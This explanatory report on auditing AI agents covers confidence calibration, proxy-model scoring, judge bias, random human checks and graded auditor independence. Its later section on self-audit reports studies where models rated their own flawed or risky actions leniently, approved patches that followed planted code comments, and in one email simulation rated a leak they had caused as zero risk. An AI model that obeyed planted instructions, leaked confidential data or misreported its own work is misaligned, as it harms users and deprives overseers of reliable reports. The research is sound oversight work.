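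Studies disagree about which of these sources is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favoured agreement over stated confidence. The paper itself finds that the best source can change with how the sources are compared, even for the same answers.

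### Proxy confidence

If a provider hides the agent's token probabilities, an auditor can compute probabilities with a different model. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) gives an open-weight proxy model the agent's context, tool descriptions and proposed call, then scores the call in four ways, which it calls readouts.

| Readout | What it measures | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
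| Verdict | Probability of "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the call is correct | A call that is wrong as a whole |
| Teacher forcing | Probability the proxy gives to the exact values in the call | Wrong values |
| Request-PMI | How much the user's request raises the probability of those values | Values the request doesn't support |
| Tool-choice competition | Whether the proxy prefers the chosen tool to similar ones | The wrong tool |

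PMI stands for pointwise mutual information:

request-PMI = log p(values | full context) − log p(values | context without the request)

A common default value can score well under teacher forcing because it is probable in almost any call. But its request-PMI would be near zero, because the request adds little to its probability.

The readouts catch different errors. On one set of tool calls, where the request left out a required value, the verdict was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.517, and teacher forcing reached 0.573. A trained combination of the two reached 0.697 on the calls where it could be computed.

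The next table compares the verdict with the agent's stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues do not name the agents, but A1 and A2 belong to one closed model family, and B is an open-weight model.

| Task | Agent | Verdict AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | A1 | 0.825 | 0.598 |
| Coding with simulated apps (AppWorld) | A1 | 0.894 | 0.788 |
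| Coding with simulated apps (AppWorld) | A2 | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | A family | 0.733 | 0.715 |
| Long tool-use conversations (BFCL) | B | 0.636 | 0.663 |

The programming result is the most striking, but it is based on only 139 solutions. The proxy in that test was also a large open-weight model, whereas Zhao and colleagues propose running a smaller one (14 to 32 billion parameters) beside an agent. They attribute the gap to code being easier to judge than to write.

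Across five datasets with 2,439 cases, a smaller proxy's verdict beat stated confidence by an average of only 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.043). That average leaves out the dataset with missing values, where the verdict was close to chance. On BFCL, the three open-weight agents assessed themselves about as well as the proxy did, and the difference on BIRD was too small to be conclusive. For the same three agents on another set of tool calls, request-PMI beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28.

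The value of reading probabilities is especially clear when both methods use the same model. Qwen3-32B assessed actions either by writing a number from 0 to 100 or through the probability of its verdict. On five of six datasets, the verdict probability had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the written number.

Whether the proxy beats agreement depends on how much the agent's calls vary. A1 and A2 repeated the identical call 94% to 96% of the time, so there was little disagreement to measure. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the proxy. For two open-weight agents that varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81 and the proxy did not clearly beat it, although the proxy needed far less computation.

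Zhao and colleagues report that the method fails on τ²-bench, where most errors are omissions. If the procurement agent never consults the register, there is no lookup call to score. τ²-bench also has no answer key for individual calls. Scoring each run as a whole still gave an AUROC of 0.679, but that figure comes from only 149 runs.

A high readout can also be a sign of error. When the correct value is unusual, the proxy may assign more probability to a familiar but wrong value, which then gets the higher teacher-forcing score. This could easily happen when a supplier changes its account and the old number appears throughout the agent's context. An auditor therefore needs labelled examples of each kind of task to find out whether a high score indicates a correct or a wrong value. After the scores were corrected for direction, the average of the verdict and teacher forcing was never more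 than 0.019 below the best score in any of six settings. The verdict alone fell as much as 0.180 below the best score, and teacher forcing alone as much as 0.165.

This evidence is mainly about discrimination, since Zhao and colleagues report AUROC and do not test whether the scores are calibrated. The scores can still help an auditor decide where to look. When the researchers planted one error in each run and allowed one check, using the proxy to choose what to check led to a repair in 92% of runs on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for a random choice.

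The benefit of showing the score to the agent was less clear. On shell-command tasks, the score raised the success rate from 39.9% to 51.8%, while a random number raised it to 44.0%. On AppWorld, the score raised the success rate from 59.5% to 73.1%, but a random number raised it to 72.7%. Without the random-number control, both results would have looked like evidence that the agent had used the information in the score.

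All three researchers work at Amazon and tested their own method. Because they withhold the agents' names, outsiders can't repeat the tests on the same models.

### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Poor stated confidence may be a matter of training, and the strongest case for self-assessment comes from Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*. Hathidara, who works at SAP, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld. At each step, the agent wrote an action and its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed. It made six attempts at each task, and the outcome of an attempt determined the reward for every confidence stated along the way:

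reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. With a 20% chance of success, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 95% earns about 0.28.

Hathidara trained four versions with variants of this reward and a control that was rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format.

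| Measure | Untrained | Format only | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |
| AUROC within the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |

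Much of the fall in ECE comes from learning the base rate, as Hathidara notes. Failed attempts last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belong to successful attempts. Average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast at the base rate would have had a Brier score of roughly 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents.

The results for the first three steps are better evidence of a real gain. The trained agents' Brier scores there were 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.151 to 0.162 that a constant prediction would have scored, and their AUROC improved too. Knowing the step number can't explain this improvement, because a score based on step number alone was at chance in these steps.

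The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. Hathidara had decided in advance to judge the method by whether confidence distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task, and none of the four versions met that criterion. By analogy, a procurement agent might learn that it often mishandles invoices from suppliers with new accounts, without getting better at recognising which ones it mishandled.

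In TextWorld, another text game, confidence over the first three steps became only slightly better at separating attempts at the same task. Its AUROC rose from 0.476 to 0.506, which is still about chance, and the format-only control reached 0.517.

Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs from three environments. The AUROC of their confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86, and the trained confidence beat it in only one environment. The live experiments used one training run per version, and in a test with a 14-billion-parameter model the improvement was too small to be conclusive.

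Even if these gains carry over to larger agents and office work, the agent can't supply its own training labels, so someone would first have to establish which payments were right.

### Moving a calibrated score to a new agent

A calibration result describes the agent and tasks tested, and may not hold for others. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, training reduced the expected calibration error of a score based on agreement from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions like those in the training data. On other questions, the error fell from 0.305 to 0.182, which is still slightly higher than the error on familiar questions before training.

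Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested how well a predictor trained on some agents' past runs performs on a different agent. The predictor is separate from the agents. It reads the opening steps of a run and predicts success or failure if it becomes at least 95% confident of either. Cao used 4,989 recorded runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and left each agent in turn out of the training to use for testing.

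Across all ten agents, the predictor's confidence in the successes it forecast was only 1.9 percentage points too high. But for gpt-5-mini, it forecast success in 235 runs with an average confidence of about 97%, and only 78% of those runs succeeded. The agent's lower overall success rate explained part of this gap, but 14 points remained after Cao corrected for it.

Differences between agents could also have arisen because each had its own version of the predictor. To check this, Cao trained a predictor on eight agents at a time and applied it to the other two. Across the pairs, the corrected gaps typically differed by 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. Both were below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance, and there was no sign of a broad failure to transfer.

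Two large errors that the pooled figures did not show persisted regardless of which other agents were in the training data. Confidence was 13.8 points too high for predicted successes by gpt-5-mini and 11.1 points too high for predicted failures by claude-opus-4.6.

A second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not confirm either error. For gpt-5-mini, the predictor's confidence was never high enough to forecast success, so the error could not be measured. For claude-opus-4.6, its confidence was 6.2 points too high across 45 forecasts of failure (interval −10.9 to 25.6). It is therefore unclear whether the errors are specific to those agents or to the particular tasks.

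Cao did not test a remedy, but recommends checking a predictor on a new agent before relying on it. The correction for success rates would not help a company that has just replaced the model behind its procurement agent, because Cao calculated it from the new agent's outcomes. The company would need a new set of payments with known outcomes.

### When a model judges the outcomes

Checking every payment by hand is expensive, so an organisation may have a language model judge which ones were right. It can measure the judge's error rates once, on a sample labelled by people, and use them to correct the judge's figures for every agent:

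estimated success rate = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Here p is the share of runs the judge passes, s is the share of real successes it passes, and t is the share of real failures it rejects. Suppose s is 90% and t is 80%. If an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs, the judge will pass 76% of all its runs, and the formula gives (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80%.

Suppose another agent also succeeds 80% of the time but produces longer runs, and the judge passes only 60% of its successes. The judge will then pass 52% of this agent's runs. The same correction gives (0.52 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 46%, which makes the second agent look far worse than the first even though they succeed equally often.

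Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this bias and cite evidence that it occurs in practice. In a benchmark of web agents, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. These figures come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun, and don't establish that length caused the drop.

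Taking a majority vote of several verdicts can worsen a judge's bias against long runs, because voting makes the judge's usual verdict more frequent even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful short runs and 40% of successful long ones. A majority vote of three independent verdicts would recognise 97% of the short ones and 35% of the long ones.

Extra verdicts also can't replace missing labels. Suppose people labelled only short runs, and the judge passes 30% of the long ones. It may be that all the long runs succeeded and the judge wrongly failed 70% of them, or that they all failed and it wrongly passed 30%. The verdicts fit both possibilities equally well, and collecting more would only measure the 30% more precisely.

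When some kinds of run have no labels, the success rate should be reported as a range. In a simulated example from Ameur and colleagues, 20% of runs were of a kind with no labels, so the success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge behaved the same on the unlabelled runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range. In theory, using three different judges can produce a single estimate without labels, but only under strong assumptions, including that their errors are independent for runs of the same kind.

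Labelling enough runs of every kind takes a lot of work. When Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 kinds, 600 labels covered kinds that made up only 21% of the runs being judged, and even 4,800 covered only about 80%.

### Random human checks with known probabilities

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of the runs being evaluated, with a known chance of checking each run. These chances can differ between runs. For example, the auditor of the 1,000 payments from the previous section, all made at 95% confidence, could have a 10% chance of checking each ordinary payment and a 50% chance of checking each payment to a supplier with a changed account. Suppose the sample and the checks turn out as follows.

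| Group | Payments | Chance of a check | Checked | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account unchanged | 950 | 10% | 95 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Account changed | 50 | 50% | 25 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | | 120 | 17 | | 50 |

Of the 120 payments checked, 17 (14%) were wrong. This overstates the overall error rate because the auditor deliberately checked a larger share of the risky payments. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each error by its chance of being checked. Each error counts as 10 among the ordinary payments and as 2 among the risky ones, which gives an estimated total of 50 wrong payments, or 5% of all payments.

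The true number is also 50, but the exact match is luck. The method guarantees only that the estimate is right on average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. A wrong payment with a 10% chance of being checked adds 10 to the total if it is checked and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average.

The same checks test the agent's calibration. Its stated confidence of 95% matches its estimated success rate overall, but among suppliers with changed accounts, only 10 of the 25 checked payments were right. A 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 23% to 59%, so even this small sample is enough to reject the agent's stated 95% for these payments.

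An auditor can add a model's judgements to make the estimate more precise. Let mᵢ be the judge-based estimate of the chance that payment i is right, φᵢ the chance of a human check, Rᵢ 1 if the check took place and 0 if not, and Yᵢ the result of the check:

estimated success rate = (1/n) Σ [ mᵢ + (Rᵢ / φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

This method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, starts with the estimate for every payment and uses the human checks to correct the errors. Suppose the estimate m is 0.9 for a payment that is wrong and has a 50% chance of being checked. If nobody checks it, it contributes 0.9. If someone does, it contributes 0.9 + 2 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.9. The average is 0, the correct value for a wrong payment. A bad judge therefore makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

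The guarantee holds only if every payment has some chance of being selected, the draws are independent, and the auditor knows the probabilities. The value of m for each payment must also be calculated without that payment's own human label, and the people doing the checks must label the payments correctly. Reviewing only the payments that suppliers complain about would not meet these conditions, because nobody knows how likely a given error is to lead to a complaint. A sample would also fail them if the company had quietly removed awkward cases from it.

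Ameur and colleagues compared the methods on a semi-synthetic benchmark with four agents. Correcting the judge's figures with fixed error rates gave a bias of up to 0.245 and never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. The 95% confidence intervals from this correction contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time. With random human checks, the bias stayed below 0.003 and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. In the separate simulation with 48 kinds of run, checking 12% of the runs kept the average error at about 0.02. The proof that the estimate is unbiased does not depend on these experiments, but how much the method would help with real agents and live judges remains untested.

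An auditor who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they seem decisive needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that allows for repeated looks. In simulations with up to 3,000 runs, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every run contained the true value throughout in only 53.5% of cases. A confidence sequence did so in 99.5%, although its intervals were wider. The method assumes that the agent stays the same, so a company that updates its agent halfway through has to start a new sequence.

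## What independence means for an auditor

Random checks give an unbiased error rate only if nobody interferes with the sample, so anyone who relies on the rate needs to know who ran the checks and what they stood to gain. Accountants have detailed rules on auditor independence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that more than 130 jurisdictions have adopted, recognised or aligned their own rules with.

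Under this code, an auditor's state of mind must be free from influence. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), explains that the auditor must also appear independent to a reasonable and informed third party. The guide lists five threats, illustrated here with invented examples from an audit of the procurement agent.

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
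| Self-interest | The audit firm hopes to sell the agent's vendor other services |
| Self-review | The auditor helped to write the agent's payment rules |
| Advocacy | The auditor has promoted the agent to other customers |
| Familiarity | The auditor has worked with the vendor's engineers for years |
| Intimidation | The vendor threatens to replace the auditor over a bad report |

A threat to independence doesn't automatically disqualify an auditor. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), which reprints the international code, tells accountants to judge how serious each threat is and to reduce any that exceeds an acceptable level. The auditor is still judged either independent or not, and Ghanem and Al-Bander object to that for audits of agents. Car safety provides a precedent for grading independence. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from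 ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, the ISO 26262 standard ties the independence of a safety assessment to the level of risk.

### What independence does not guarantee

The accountants' code lists integrity, objectivity, and professional competence and due care as principles for all accountants, and adds independence as a requirement for audits. An auditor can have some of these qualities without the others. An outside firm with no ties to the company would be independent, but it might never learn of the rule about the supplier register and so wrongly report that the payment to 2086 was in order. The vendor's engineers might correctly report that the agent took the number from its memory, but a reader couldn't tell whether they would have been as quick to report a fault in their own software.

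Independence is also different from access, and the two can conflict. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that an organisation assessing its own system benefits from access to relevant material. It found that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones at the time. But NTIA considers self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be.

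An independent auditor can still be inaccurate. One who flags every payment will catch every wrong one but also flag every correct one, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to include the rate of false findings wherever someone has measured it. They also warn of "well-attested irrelevance" when a badly designed audit receives a high independence grade.

Independence matters because most readers cannot repeat the audit. They have to decide whether the auditor would have found and reported a fault if there had been one.

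### Principal, substrate and evidence

The accounting rules on independence are about people and money. Suppose an auditor with no financial interest in the outcome reviews the payments using an AI agent that runs on the same model as the procurement agent. Nobody has influenced the auditor, but the reviewing agent may accept the unverified note for the same reason the procurement agent did. The auditor may also be reading logs that the vendor could have edited. An accountant might call these problems of method and evidence rather than independence, but either one can make an audit worthless even when the auditor is impartial.

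Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade three kinds of independence from 0 to 3:

- Principal independence (P) concerns who controls the auditor.
- Substrate independence (S) concerns the technology that auditor and auditee share. A system's substrate is its model, the data used to fine-tune and align that model, its tools, its safeguards and its hosting.
- Evidence independence (E) concerns whether the auditee, its provider or its host could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing.

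"Substrate" is their term, and other researchers discuss the same problem under the names "monoculture" or "correlated failure". Two systems can share part of a substrate. For example, agents from different vendors may use the same software to connect to a company's databases.

| Grade | Principal (P) | Substrate (S) | Evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
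| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Some differences, but shared tools | Logs the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different vendor and tools | Signed records of tool calls in a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Models from several vendors plus a rule-based check on the crucial points, with all components disclosed | Records from a protected environment that proves which code ran, or outputs with a mathematical proof of how the model produced them |

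The rule-based check at S = 3 could be an ordinary program that compares the account paid with the account in the register, so a persuasive note would have no effect on it.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit graded (3, 2, 1) for P, S and E gets a 1. The evidence grade is likewise the lowest grade among the records the opinion depends on, so ten signed records and one ordinary log entry give an E of 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimum grades of (1, 1, 1) for low-risk uses, (2, 2, 2) for high-risk uses and (3, 2, 3) for safety-critical ones. At every grade, a named person has to issue the opinion, although AI systems may gather the evidence.

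The same rubric applies when an agent audits an ordinary business process. If a model checks invoices drafted by another model of the same family, S is 0.

If either side does not disclose its components, S cannot be higher than 1 because, as they put it, "unknown is not independent". They expect vendors to contest this rule. An audit firm might use a model that has nothing in common with the procurement agent's, yet miss the high-risk minimum because the model's vendor keeps its components secret. The rule may also reward companies for withholding information. A company that admits its two agents are identical gets a 0, but one that discloses nothing might get a 1 if nobody can prove the overlap. Giving undisclosed components a 0 would remove that incentive but be even harsher on firms whose vendors won't cooperate.

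Disclosures can also be wrong without anyone lying. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safeguards that ran without most of its rules loaded and gave no warning. A list of installed components would not have revealed this, so they want the record to show the configuration that was active during the run.

### Four difficult cases

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the regulator's audit in this table themselves. The other rows apply their rubric to the procurement agent.

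| Audit | P | S | E | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's operators ask a fresh instance of the same model to review the provider's logs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The developer's internal audit team uses another vendor's model and tools, with signed and witnessed records | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| An outside firm uses its own model, but attribution tools supplied by the auditee | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A regulator's auditor runs the auditee's model on self-reported logs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

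A fresh instance starts with an empty context, so it has no stake in the earlier conclusion. If the operators leave out the agent's reasoning, that won't influence it either. This may help, but it earns no credit under the rubric because the instance has the same weights as the agent. If the note led the agent to its conclusion, it may lead the fresh instance to the same one. Having a regulator run the fresh instance would raise P but leave S at 0.

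The internal team cannot get an overall grade above 1, however good its technology and records are. This limit seems too crude for some companies, because many internal audit departments report to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. The rubric has no grade for this arrangement, since P = 1 describes a team in the same reporting line and P = 2 requires a separate organisation.

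The outside firm is harder to classify. The attribution tools don't affect how the agent behaves, so they are not strictly part of a shared substrate, but their scores are evidence that the auditee could have shaped. If the tools treat the agent's stored memory as fixed text and never delete it, the memory can't receive a score, and the firm might blame the note in good faith. If the firm's opinion depends on those scores, they deserve no more trust than logs the auditee controls, so E is 1. The firm could reach E = 2 by running the deletions with its own software on signed and witnessed records.

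The regulator's auditor has the strongest possible mandate but still gets an overall grade of 0, because it uses the auditee's model, which is likely to miss what the agent missed, and relies on the agent's own account, which cannot show what the agent left out. The three separate grades are more useful here than the overall one because they show that the regulator needs different technology and better records, not more legal powers.

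### The case for the lowest grade

The argument for using the lowest grade assumes that someone wants an audit opinion that the agent doesn't deserve. That person needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control will sign any opinion, one who uses the same model as the agent will miss the same faults, and altered records can support any story. Strength in other areas doesn't prevent this, so Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that an overall grade above the lowest individual grade overstates the auditor's independence.

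Averaging the three grades would overstate the strength of some audits. An audit graded (3, 3, 0) averages 2, the same as one graded (2, 2, 2), even though the auditor in the first relies entirely on the agent's account of what happened.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also used a numerical model to compare ways of combining the grades, covering all 64 possible sets of grades. For each set, the model gives the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed, taking the worst result across four types of fault. They put this chance and the combined grade on the same scale, from 0 to 1. The average grade overstated the chance in 92% of the sets, and the lowest grade did so in 27%. These percentages come from inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits.

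The first version of the paper presented this result as the main reason to prefer the lowest grade. The revised version withdraws that claim, because any sufficiently pessimistic rule would rarely overstate the assurance. Multiplying the three grades, for example, overstated it in only 16% of combinations but understated it in 34%, compared with 23% for the lowest grade. The revised version keeps the lowest grade because of the argument about deliberate deception and because that grade is easy to read.

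That argument fits poorly with Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model. It treats a low grade as a complete failure, but in the model, an internal audit team still reports 60% of the faults it finds. If that assumption is realistic, better technology can partly make up for a weaker reporting line. An internal team graded (1, 3, 3) had a worst-case detection rate of 52% in the model, compared with 46% for an audit that just met the high-risk minimum of (2, 2, 2). An audit graded (2, 3, 2) also did considerably better than one at the safety-critical minimum of (3, 2, 3). They now describe these minimums as placeholders.

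The lowest grade is therefore a sensible warning when someone may be trying to corrupt the audit. But it poorly predicts how well an audit will catch honest mistakes, because each weakness lowers the chance of detecting them without eliminating it.

### What a single grade hides

The grades are ordinal, so they rank arrangements without measuring the distance between them. P = 2 is more independent than P = 1, but that step may not be as large as the one from S = 1 to S = 2. Taking the lowest of three grades assumes that the scales are comparable, and the ranking of audits can depend on how someone labels the grades.

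The internal team, graded (1, 3, 3), has a lower overall grade than an outside audit graded (2, 2, 2), 1 against 2. Relabelling the four levels of P as 0, 2.2, 2.6 and 3 keeps them in the same order but changes the internal team's grades to (2.2, 3, 3) and the outside audit's to (2.6, 2, 2). The internal team now ranks higher, 2.2 against 2, although neither audit has changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this weakness in the rule.

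Audits with the same overall grade can also differ greatly. The internal team graded (1, 3, 3) and a regulator's auditor graded (3, 3, 1) both get an overall grade of 1. In the numerical model, the internal team finds and reports more than half of the faults of every type. The regulator's auditor does better on faults that show up in the provider's logs, but never detects an operator who rewrites those logs. If an audit is graded (1, 1, 1), raising any one of the three grades leaves the overall grade at 1, even though raising E improves the worst-case result and raising P or S does not.

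When two combinations had different overall grades, the higher-graded one had better worst-case detection in about 70% of pairs, the same in 24% and worse in 5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades, with the overall grade as a summary. A buyer comparing two audits should look at the three grades before the overall grade.

Taiko Toeda, of the Tokyo company MOBIUS, replicated the numerical results from the published code. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit him with two qualifications to their claims about panels of auditors that share a model. Such a replication can confirm the calculations but not the assumptions behind them. To test the assumptions, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in agents and measuring how many faults auditors at each substrate grade catch.

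Only one outside organisation is known to have applied the rubric. Joel Hillier, of the verification company Certisyn, graded his company's own systems at P = 2 and E = 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander report this as a worked example, not an established result, because a company's grade of itself is a P = 0 claim.

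## The argument that an agent cannot independently audit itself

"An agent cannot independently audit itself" can mean two things. The first is that a self-audit is not independent, which is true almost by definition. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an agent's review of its own work the lowest grade for principal independence. The second is that a self-audit therefore gives outsiders little assurance, which doesn't follow from the definition. An agent could lack independence and still report every mistake it made, and anyone who knew this would have good reason to rely on its reports. How close real agents come to that is an empirical question.

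Accountants who write about AI tend to treat the two claims as one. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, compares an AI system's account of its own reliability to a management representation, which is a company's statement about itself that an auditor still has to check. It lists three conditions for a proper audit: the auditor is independent of the entity, has unrestricted access to its records, and applies a standard set by an outside authority. A self-audit isn't independent, but it could meet the other two conditions, and it might have better access to the records than an outside firm would. The conditions describe what the profession requires, but not how much a reader should trust an audit opinion that fails one of them.

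### Four premises and a calculation

The argument that a self-audit gives little assurance has four premises.

1. Bias: a reviewer that favours its own work gives too good an opinion of it.
2. Shared error: a reviewer tends to miss an error when whatever caused the error also affects the reviewer.
3. Self-written record: an auditee can write the same record whether or not it is true.
4. A self-audit has all three defects.

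Each defect makes it more likely that a faulty agent will give itself a clean report. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

P(faulty | clean) = P(clean | faulty) × P(faulty) / [ P(clean | faulty) × P(faulty) + P(clean | sound) × P(sound) ]

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a vendor's procurement agent is faulty, meaning that it will pay an outdated account if a note or an old memory suggests it. Suppose also that a sound agent gives itself a clean report 98% of the time and a faulty one does so 90% of the time. A clean report then lowers the chance of a fault only slightly, from 10% to (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90), or 9.3%. The next table adds an outside audit that misses only 20% of faulty agents. All the numbers are invented.

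| Audit | Clean report if sound | Clean report if faulty | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 98% | 90% | 9.3% | 36% |
| Outside audit | 98% | 20% | 2.2% | 82% |

The self-audit's clean reports are right 91% of the time, only slightly better than the 90% a customer would achieve by assuming that every agent was sound. For a clean report to lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 5%, the self-audit would have to flag at least 54% of faulty agents.

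The dispute therefore depends on what share of faults a self-audit detects. Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model suggests that the share is very low even for a better arrangement, a conventional internal audit with a real audit team, a second agent of the same model family and the provider's logs. In the model, such an audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. A self-audit that did equally well would lower the customer's 10% only to 9.6%. But the 5.9% depends on two inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose: how often the two agents fail for the same reason, and how often the internal team reports what it finds. The figure therefore illustrates how poorly such an audit could perform, and its typical performance would still have to be measured.

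### Whether models go easy on their own work

The most direct test of the bias premise holds an action fixed and changes only how the model comes to judge it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared three formats:

- Fresh context: the action appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- Same turn: the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.
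- Previous turn: the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025. In the main task, a model wrote a patch for a bug and rated how correct it was, and the researchers ran the project's own tests to check whether the patch worked. In another task, they planted comments in the code that led the model to write a security hole, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. In other tasks, models operated a computer or an email account.

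In a fresh context, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose mainly for the failing patches. This makes a clean report weaker evidence that an agent is sound, because faulty agents become more likely to produce one while sound agents do not become much more likely to.

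Some of the other effects were larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction when the format implied that the model had written the patch. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

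The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches written by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that implied Claude had written them. With ready-made essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the format implied that the essay was their own. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points in the model's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B, on a ten-point scale. Ratings of some ready-made computer actions did become more lenient. Still, a developer who tests a self-monitoring agent only on actions it did not generate could wrongly conclude that its ratings are fair.

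Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. Scores for "your patch" and "another model's patch" were typically within half a point of each other. The ratings depended instead on the patch's position in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were short and simple, and that they did not test agents over many turns.

Studies of self-preference, a related effect in which a model chooses its own answer over someone else's, give more mixed results. The effect is easy to overestimate, because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better, or choose almost at random when the question is too hard for it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model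 and measured whether the judge still chose it. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, and none did for GPT-4 judging news summaries.

Some larger models kept a real preference for their own answers. On 58 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it favoured another model's wrong answers.

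Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, most of them from 2026. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so that writing style could not reveal the author, and then all ten rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference fell to 0.003 points once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied (on every criterion, at least 81% of each one's ratings fell on two adjacent scores).

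Calling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of its actual source. This conflicts with what Khullar and colleagues found for code. One possible reason is that a patch can be rated against a correct answer, while a story's appeal can't. In a second test with research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

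Neither set of results supports the idea that models generally favour their own work. But they also don't repeat the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, so a narrower version of the bias premise still stands: an agent asked in the same conversation about something it has just done is likely to rate a bad action too highly.

### Shared errors and self-written records

Suppose the procurement agent treats any account number it has seen twice as verified. It finds 2086 in the note and in its memory, and pays. If the same model then reviews the payment with the same habit, it will find the number twice and approve, even if it doesn't favour its own work. How often models share such faults has to be measured, and the more their errors correlate, the less a second review adds.

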